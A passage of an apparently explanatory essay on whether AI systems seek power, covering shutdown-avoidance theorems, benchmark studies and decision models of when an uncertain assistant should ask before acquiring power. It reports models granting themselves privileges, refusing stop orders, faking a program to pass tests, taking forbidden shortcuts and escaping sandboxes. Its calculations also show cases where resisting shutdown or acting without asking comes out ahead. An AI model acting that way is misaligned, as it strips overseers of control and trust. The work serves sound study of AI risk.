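This is a good reply to the worry that a powerful machine would be too literal-minded to understand what "cure cancer" means. However, GPT-4o was answering a question about a plan and had nothing to gain from the plan. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a system can also recognise the moral reasons against an act without being motivated by them.

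Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people who regard power-seeking as inevitable have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. In his view, they picture a system with one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still takes the risk seriously, because training is hard to control and could leave a model with strange or destructive traits. Critics reply that the argument needs neither inevitability nor a single goal, since power is also useful to agents with many goals. This reply defends the claim that power is useful, but whether such an agent would pursue power still depends on how much weight its other goals have, as in Thorstad's example of the bank.

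### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the counting results to trained agents. They define the "training-compatible goal set" as every reward function under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are best. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

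Krakovna and Kramár then suppose that the agent arrives in a new state, where it can either shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it gets one last reward. If it carries on, it can reach n states that it can revisit for ever. Training included none of these states, so rearranging their rewards doesn't change what the agent does in training, and every goal produced this way is still in the set.

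If shutting down is best under a compatible goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the n states produces a goal under which it isn't. So for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it, which means that at least n/(n + 1) of compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

The swap also works only if the agent is patient enough. Suppose the agent reaches a room one step later than it could have shut down, and then stays there. With a discount rate of γ, its visits to the room count for γ/(1 − γ) in total. This must be greater than 1, so γ must be above 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the visits count for 99, so shutting down is better only if its one-time reward is more than 99 times the room's reward per step.

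Much of this bias comes from how the model treats shutdown. At the fork in Turner's model, an agent that was off kept receiving the reward for being off. In this model, the agent receives that reward only once, and no reward can be negative, so staying on is never worse than receiving nothing. An agent that lost a little utility with every step, as Sia does while the customer waits for milk, could have good reason to finish and shut down.

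Krakovna and Kramár list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- That goal is a random draw from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Belrose and Pope attack the assumption that the goal is drawn at random. In the discussion of their essay, a commenter pointed to another result from the same research on CoinRun. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin, although an enormous number of odd goals would still have fitted everything it had seen. The number of goals that fitted the training was therefore a poor guide to what the agent learned.

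The last assumption also fits language models poorly. It allows the rewards for new states to be anything at all, even when those states resemble ones seen in training. If a model has learned from thousands of conversations to stop when people tell it to, we would expect it to treat a new request to stop in much the same way. But the theorem does show that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals, so any confidence about new situations has to come from knowing how training generalises.

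### When power pays in training

A training process that is far from random could still favour power. In the earlier calculation, an agent that used ten steps to double its speed did better on any task longer than 20 steps. Training on longer tasks would therefore reinforce speeding up first, whatever the tasks were about, while training on shorter ones would discourage it.

Ngo and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility. A capable system with an unintended goal would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. After its release, it could seek power more directly.

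Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether such tendencies grew during the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to favour the better answer in each of many pairs, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, on matters such as evading shutdown, copying oneself, breaking into computers and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model judged whether each answer contained that kind of reasoning.

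| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After comparing pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three started to. If the training in between had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The rate of instrumental answers also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. The evidence for the peak in the middle is weaker, because two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final version.

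These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined towards power. They are weak evidence about training on long tasks where resources help, because a checker that marks a sum right or wrong gives a model hardly any reason to gather resources. The benchmark also measures what a model writes, often in reply to a leading prompt. One prompt asks how the model would handle climate sceptics at a conference, and invites it to include steps that people might not notice. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that the final version may only have become less likely to express power-seeking reasoning.

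Training can also produce preferences that nobody intended. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the training objectives did not explain many of them. None of these is a preference for power, but they make it less likely that a model will want only what its developers rewarded.

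### Agents with tools

Other researchers have measured what models do when they can act. In *SysAdmin* (2026), Azarm, Wei and Nambiar put seven models, all older than the current flagships, in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, such as setting up secure logins or creating a user with limited access. A model could also give itself extra privileges, install hidden monitoring or set up a way to get back in later, none of which the tasks required. Each model repeated the ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In two of the conditions, the researchers told the model they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests.

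An automated judge flagged 51 of the tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion than power-seeking. It finished its task, saw the next one in the queue and started on it without instructions. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told a model to expand its privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The reviewers examined only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, so the judge may have missed subtler cases.

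The low rates also exclude refusals to stop working. During the runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the models a security alert, with the correct code, telling them to abandon their work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 per cent. The researchers' definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, but they scored these refusals separately. This is defensible given the models' stated reasons. Claude reasoned that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message, so an attacker might have stolen the code. A model can therefore ignore a genuine order to stop without seeking power, although its refusal would be just as much of a problem for the people trying to stop it.

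*SysAdmin* also provides evidence against Thorstad's suggestion that understanding their instructions keeps models from exploiting badly specified goals. When GPT-5 mini couldn't build a piece of database software, it read the test file and made a fake program that returned the expected answers. The stakes were trivial, but its written reasoning shows that it understood the instruction and the purpose of the test, and planned to satisfy the checks without doing the work.

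Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied what makes models break rules. They built seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is about to run out, and the model can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. The researchers ran ten models three times on each task under eight different conditions, for a total of 1,680 trials. They scored the trials mainly by checking the state of the simulated computer afterwards.

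The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. A model that never took the shortcut in its 168 trials might still do so occasionally, since a model that took it 1.8 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result.

The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate. In the ordinary version, the models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 trials. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models used it in about 8 per cent of trials if it helped with the task and in less than 1 per cent if it didn't. So they took the shortcut more often when it was more useful, as instrumental convergence would lead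 us to expect. But many of the shortcuts involve no lasting gain in power, and in most cases the model tried the official procedure first.

Small changes to the setup also affected the models' behaviour. In a follow-up where the official procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

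### Tests that a model may recognise

Such behaviour can change from one version of a model to the next. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that in Anthropic's controlled tests Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which it is meant to work. The model had also become better at finding security flaws, so greater hacking skill need not make a model more inclined to escape.

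Results like this are hard to interpret if a model can detect that it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier research in which models behaved differently when they detected an evaluation.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 95 of 100 cases and breaks the rules only in the other five. Evaluators would record a rate of 5 per cent, although the model broke the rules every time it did not suspect a test. A model may also suspect a test without acting differently, but a low rate is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test nearly every time. In *Instrumental Choices*, reviewers found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, though models may not write down everything that affects their behaviour. Monitoring models at work may not catch what tests miss. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute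 (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

A model can also become less careful if it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after evaluators had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access.

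### Small gains and large ones

These experiments offered only small gains: some cloud credits, a higher test score, and a few extra privileges on one computer. Tarsney's argument gives the most reason to worry when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a model's record of turning down small gains may be weak evidence of what it would do then.

Suppose a model counts breaking a rule as a loss of 10 units of utility, and the shortcuts that break the rule in its tests are worth between 1 and 9. It will never take one. But it would break the rule for a 5 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 units, with nothing else to lose, because that chance is worth 50. A second model that refuses to break the rule however much it could gain would have the same test record. Raising the stakes in the prompt doesn't distinguish the two, because telling a model that a task matters more gives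 it no more power. A convincing test would need to offer a prize large enough to tempt the first model, but nobody can safely offer a real one, and a capable model might recognise a fake.

Thorstad could fairly answer that we judge people on the same kind of evidence. We trust friends because of how they behave in ordinary life, though nobody has tested whether they would accept control of the world. That works because we know a lot about how people's character carries over from small temptations to larger ones. The favourable reading of a model's record depends on training instilling scruples that carry over in a similar way. That may well be true, but the measurements so far come almost entirely from small temptations.

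## An uncertain assistant: whether it would ask before acquiring power

Developers can't be sure what goals training will produce, so some researchers want to build assistants that are also unsure about their goals and can ask their principals before acting. The objections to instrumental convergence make it less likely that acquiring power is best under every hypothesis such an assistant has about its goals. But if it is best under only some of them, the assistant still has to decide whether the difference matters enough to ask.

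### Two kinds of uncertainty

The probabilities that Turner, Gallow and Tarsney assign to goals describe what an observer should expect of an agent whose goals the observer doesn't know. An uncertain assistant's probabilities are instead about what its principals value. Even if 90 of every 100 possible machines would want to seize a town's power station, an assistant that works for the town council and has read the minutes of its meetings could be almost certain that the council doesn't want the station seized. Results about randomly drawn goals therefore apply to the assistant only if its value hypotheses, and the probabilities it gives them, resemble the goals and probabilities in those results.

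The assistant's hypotheses about what people want may well differ from random goals in how often they favour acquiring power. They may favour it less, because most people would object to a machine taking control of their affairs, and a system trained on human writing has read that objection many times. They could also favour it more. If developers made an assistant uncertain only about which colour of paperclip people prefer, every hypothesis would favour gathering metal.

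*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) links uncertainty about values directly to instrumental convergence. The paper starts from results in ethics that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy certain sets of compelling principles, and it recommends uncertain objectives for high-stakes systems. It conjectures that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are certain will almost always disempower others, and that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

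That exception does not settle most of the dispute, because people who believe in instrumental convergence think that anyone who can switch a machine off threatens nearly every objective it could have. Uncertainty alone is also not enough to make an assistant ask before acquiring power. The assistant choosing between hypotheses A, B and C at the start was very unsure what its principals valued, yet acquiring power was best under all three.

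The figures below show how much a question would be worth to such an agent, which the conjectures don't cover. They come from extending Gallow's and Tarsney's models and don't appear in either philosopher's paper.

### One dissenting hypothesis

Asking is worthless only when one act is at least as good as every alternative under every hypothesis with a nonzero probability. Asking can therefore be useful even when acquiring power is best under a large majority of hypotheses.

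In the original example, acquiring power was worth 6 under hypothesis C and leaving it alone was worth 3. Suppose that under C the principals would instead be badly harmed.

| Value hypothesis | Probability | Acquire power | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | −4 | 5 |
| Expected utility | | 6.6 | 4.7 |

An assistant that can't ask still acquires power, since the expected utility of doing so is 6.6, compared with 4.7 for leaving it alone. If it asks first, it acquires power under A and B and leaves it alone under C, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.4. Asking raises expected utility by 1.8. The whole gain comes from C, which has a probability of 0.2 and in which the answer prevents a loss of 9.

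Now suppose the assistant gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. Acquiring power has an expected utility of 9.08, and asking first is worth 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. If asking also lowers utility by even 0.1, say because it delays a project, the assistant does better to acquire power without asking, despite knowing there is a one in a hundred chance that its principals would be horrified.

A worse outcome under C makes asking worth more. If acquiring power were worth −95 there, the loss would be 100 and asking would be worth 1. If it were worth −995, the expected loss would be 10, which is more than the expected gain of 4.56 under A and B. An assistant that couldn't ask would then not acquire power. Asking would be worth 4.56, because the assistant could acquire power if it learned that A or B was true. As in the off-switch game, the value of asking is the smaller of the expected gain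 and the expected loss.

For this reason, an assistant shouldn't decide whether to ask solely by comparing how likely each act is to be best. One rule in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* is to take the act most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. With hypothesis C at 0.01, acquiring power leads by 99 per cent to 1, so under any ordinary margin the assistant would acquire it without asking, even if the result under C were −995. The same rule would make the assistant interrupt its principals when little is at stake, such as in a choice between two brands of stapler that are equally likely to be best.

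The next table shows how the size of a majority relates to the value of asking when no hypothesis involves a disaster. Each act's value varies across hypotheses like an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but acquiring power has the higher average value.

| Average advantage of acquiring power | Share of probability on hypotheses that favour it | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
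| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.01 |

As the majority grows from 76 to 98 per cent, the value of asking falls by a factor of more than 20. The minority shrinks, and the hypotheses left in it tend to be ones where acquiring power is only slightly worse. If values followed a bell curve, most assistants would therefore not ask when the majority was 98 per cent. But bell curves make extreme losses very rare, and the fear about powerful machines is that a mistake could be extreme.

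### What the earlier results leave to ask about

Under Tarsney's strongest results, an uncertain assistant has no need to ask whether to take power, because power that extends its options in every direction is better under every hypothesis except those under which it makes no difference. For example, an assistant that could gain the ability to lobby for any of a town's three planned buildings would gain that ability and then ask which building to lobby for.

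That is true only while the assistant's hypotheses are all about buildings. Suppose each hypothesis values one building at 1 and the others at 0, so that the influence is worth 1/6 once the assistant knows which building to support. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the council dislikes machines meddling in planning, and would count the meddling itself as a loss of 1. In that case, taking the influence would produce a net loss of 5/6. Asking first would avoid this loss, so it is worth 10 per cent of 5/6, or about 0.08. Principals may care how decisions are made and who makes them, which gives an assistant something to ask about that a model of outcomes alone omits.

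The majorities in Turner's theorems differ because they allow some hypotheses to favour switching off. At the fork with three rooms, an assistant whose four hypotheses each rewarded a different end state gained 0.25 by asking before it entered the hall rather than after. With 99 rooms and 100 equally likely hypotheses, it would get 0.99 by asking in the hall, so asking earlier would add only 0.01. But these figures depend on giving "my principals want me off" the same probability as every other hypothesis. If the assistant gave it a probability of 0.3, asking at the fork would be worth 0.3 more than asking in the hall, however many rooms there were.

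Asking first can save an assistant very little time on errands. The assistant in the earlier example could walk to the shop in 12 minutes or spend 10 minutes repairing a bicycle that halves the trip. If its principals are equally likely to want one delivery or 100, and it can't ask which, it should repair the bicycle, for an average total of 313 minutes against 606 on foot. Asking first would save 4 minutes if they want one delivery and nothing if they want 100, which is 2 minutes on average. A question that takes five minutes to settle therefore isn't worth asking, even though the best choice depends on the answer.

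Asking is worth much more under Gallow's conditions. With two certain acts and values drawn from a bell curve, it was worth about 0.56 (exactly, 1/√π). That figure depends on the bell curve as well as the standard deviation of 1. If every value were instead equally likely to be 1 or −1, which has the same standard deviation, asking would be worth 0.5. Asking is also worth less when the acts leave more to chance. If each act could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, the value would fall from 0.56 to 0.28, because the good and bad surprises within each act partly cancel out. Correlation between the values of the two results also lowers the value of asking, to 0.18 when the correlation is 0.9.

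Having more options, however, makes asking more valuable. With ten acts whose outcomes are certain instead of two, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the assistant would forgo all of that gain, on average, if it chose blindly. So an assistant whose hypotheses were as disordered as Gallow's random desires would readily ask questions. Real hypotheses about what people value have a good deal in common, which makes many questions unnecessary.

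Tarsney's comparison of a veto with a promotion shows that timing can matter too. A veto left three of the town's four possible buildings equally likely, while a promotion raised one building's chance to 1/2. Suppose the assistant can have only one of these powers, and thinks its principals are as likely to hate only the pool as to like only the pool.

| What the assistant does | Pool is the only bad building | Pool is the only good building | Expected utility |
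|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then chooses a veto or a promotion | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Takes the veto, then asks how to use it | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Takes the promotion, then asks how to use it | 5/6 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Promotes the pool without asking | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

An assistant that never asks can't have more than a 0.5 chance of a good result, because whatever raises that chance under one hypothesis lowers it by the same amount under the other. Asking first raises the chance by 0.25. The assistant would still get two thirds of that increase if it asked after choosing its kind of power, so asking beforehand adds only the last third, about 0.08. If it were 90 per cent sure that the pool was the one bad building, this added benefit would shrink to less than 0.02.

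Sufficiently flexible power removes even this. With a shortlist of two buildings, the assistant can ask late and still expect 0.75, and with absolute power over the choice, it can ask late and expect 1. So the kind of power Tarsney thinks most tempting is also the kind an assistant loses least by taking before it asks. Its principals might get the building they wanted without ever having agreed to give the assistant that power.

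### When the answer may be wrong

The off-switch game shows how an assistant should allow for its principals' mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs more often when less is at stake. If an act is worth U more to the human than switching the machine off, the human allows it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. When the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, its incentive to wait for the human's decision equals one term minus another. The first term is the variance of those beliefs multiplied by how strongly, on average, the human's decision responds to U. The second is the size of the machine's best guess about U multiplied by the probability that the human overrules that guess. If the human's decision had no connection with U, the first term would be zero and the machine would have no incentive to wait.

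The model's results for the table in which hypothesis C has a probability of 0.2 differ considerably between principals. With β = 1, the principals hardly ever make a mistake about acquiring power, and waiting for permission is worth 1.76, nearly the full 1.8. With β = 5, it is worth 0.5. With β = 10, the principals would refuse 38 per cent of the time under A, where they should agree, and agree 29 per cent of the time under C, where they should refuse. Waiting would then leave the assistant 0.15 worse off, so it would go ahead without permission. An assistant that underestimates people's judgement could wrongly make the same decision, and nobody would have the chance to correct it.

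*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that first estimates the human's utilities from signals about their preferences. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is still uncertain about those utilities. A learning method that produces a single confident estimate is therefore dangerous, even when the estimate is usually good.

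Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra doubt strengthens its incentive to wait but worsens its decisions about what to propose, and this harm grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. An assistant equally unsure about a thousand possible actions would have little idea which to ask about.

### Pie crusts and Martians

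Asking late can be sensible. On the podcast TalkRL, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explains an example from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which he wrote with colleagues. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A system that settled what Alice wanted before it began to act could not form this plan, because the plan relies on an answer the robot doesn't have yet.

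An assistant might treat money or computing power as the robot treats pie crust, as something to prepare now because it will be useful whatever its user turns out to want. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm the early step does if the user wants something else. Suppose starting the crust early is worth 1 if Alice wants pie, but there is a 10 per cent chance that she has changed her mind and wants soup. If the robot would then have wasted flour worth 2, its expected gain is 0.9 and its expected loss is 0.2, so it should start. If the early step would instead do 20 units of irreversible damage, the expected loss is 2, so the robot should wait for Alice. Taking control of a town's power station looks more like the second case.

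Shah also describes a household robot that asks only questions whose answers affect its plans. A badly designed robot might ask Alice when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. A better one would not ask about the aliens until a landing looked likely. This is considerate, but the same reasoning would keep an assistant from asking about power. If it expects to acquire power whatever Alice says, her opinion is irrelevant to its plans.

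The assistant may also learn what people want without asking. In another of Shah's examples, the robot sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl. An assistant that had watched people guard their independence for long enough might correctly avoid acquiring power without asking, so a failure to ask isn't in itself a bad sign.

### Learning first and deferring never

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this ability to learn by watching defeats the plan of using uncertainty to keep machines under control. His argument, in *Problem of fully updated deference*, grants that people know more about the machine's ideal goal than the machine does. Suppose the machine has 100 equally likely hypotheses about that goal, with nothing in common, and can score at most 1 under the true one. If it guesses, its expected score is 0.01. If people would achieve 0.3 by themselves,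 letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But it would do better still to stay on, study people until it knows which hypothesis is true, and then pursue that goal itself for a score close to 1. It can foresee this now, so it already has a reason to resist shutdown. Designers could try to make the truth impossible to learn by observation, but then the machine would learn nothing from what people do and would have no reason to defer to them.

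The argument gives more reason to doubt that an uncertain assistant would defer to people than to doubt that it would ask them questions. A machine that wants to know what people value has good reason to ask them, as the paperclip-maker in Astral Codex Ten's story does when it asks about their favourite colour. But it would no longer let their answer settle the matter. It may also want some power before it asks, enough to make sure that it is still running when the answers come in.

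In an exchange with Yudkowsky reported by Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell replied that continuing to run and observe is itself an act that a machine can propose. If continuing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to worry about it. If it might do harm, for example because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine should ask whether to continue, because a refusal would be informative.

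This is a good answer when people's decisions are the best evidence the machine can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their game assumes these decisions are the only evidence, and that with other sources a machine might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The table with C at 0.2 shows how strong the incentive to do this could be. With principals at β = 5, waiting for permission gives an expected utility of 7.1, while an assistant that could learn the truth by watching them, without losing any utility, and then decide for itself would expect 8.4.

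Principals who depend on an assistant may be afraid to refuse it, and if they would say yes whatever they wanted, it would learn nothing about their wishes from their answer. An assistant that understood this would have a reason to ask before acquiring power rather than after. It could still prefer to watch them secretly beforehand, so this is a reason only against seizing power first and asking later.

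### Hypotheses the assistant has ruled out

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how accurate the machine's estimate of human values will be once it has learned all it can. Russell thinks the paperclip example assumes a machine that was certain of something terrible from the outset, which could happen only if its designers gave every reasonable account of human values a probability of zero. He adds that even if they had ruled out the true goal, a machine pursuing a very similar one could still give people 99.9 per cent of what they might have had. This holds only if a small error in the goal stays small after a powerful machine has optimised for it. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people currently know how to write down will end up far from human values. In his view, the machine stops looking for evidence when further information is worth less than the resources needed to get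 it, and by then its best estimate may be disastrously wrong.

If an assistant can ask questions, it matters a lot whether it gives a hypothesis a small probability or zero. Suppose it gives hypothesis C a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest between A and B in the ratio of 5 to 3. Its principals would object to its acquiring power with probability 0.95 if C were true, and by mistake with probability 0.05 if it weren't. After one objection, the probability of C rises to about 2 per cent, and the assistant still prefers to go ahead. After a second, independent objection it is 27 per cent, which is not quite enough to change the assistant's mind. After a third it is 87 per cent, and the assistant decides not to acquire power. If the assistant had given C a probability of zero, no number of objections would have changed that, because the standard rule for updating probabilities can't raise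 one from zero. It would also have calculated that asking was worthless, so it would probably never have heard the objections.

Designers can avoid an outright zero by giving the assistant a very wide range of hypotheses, but the assistant has to reason about all of them, and Shah points out that doing this exactly takes an impractical amount of computation. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), several earlier experiments with assistants of this type used around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. No machine can check that many one at a time to see whether they all favour the same act. Suppose an assistant instead examined 50 hypotheses, drawn at random according to their probabilities. If the hypotheses under which acquiring power was wrong had a combined probability of 1 per cent, the assistant would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time and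 wrongly conclude that it had nothing to ask.
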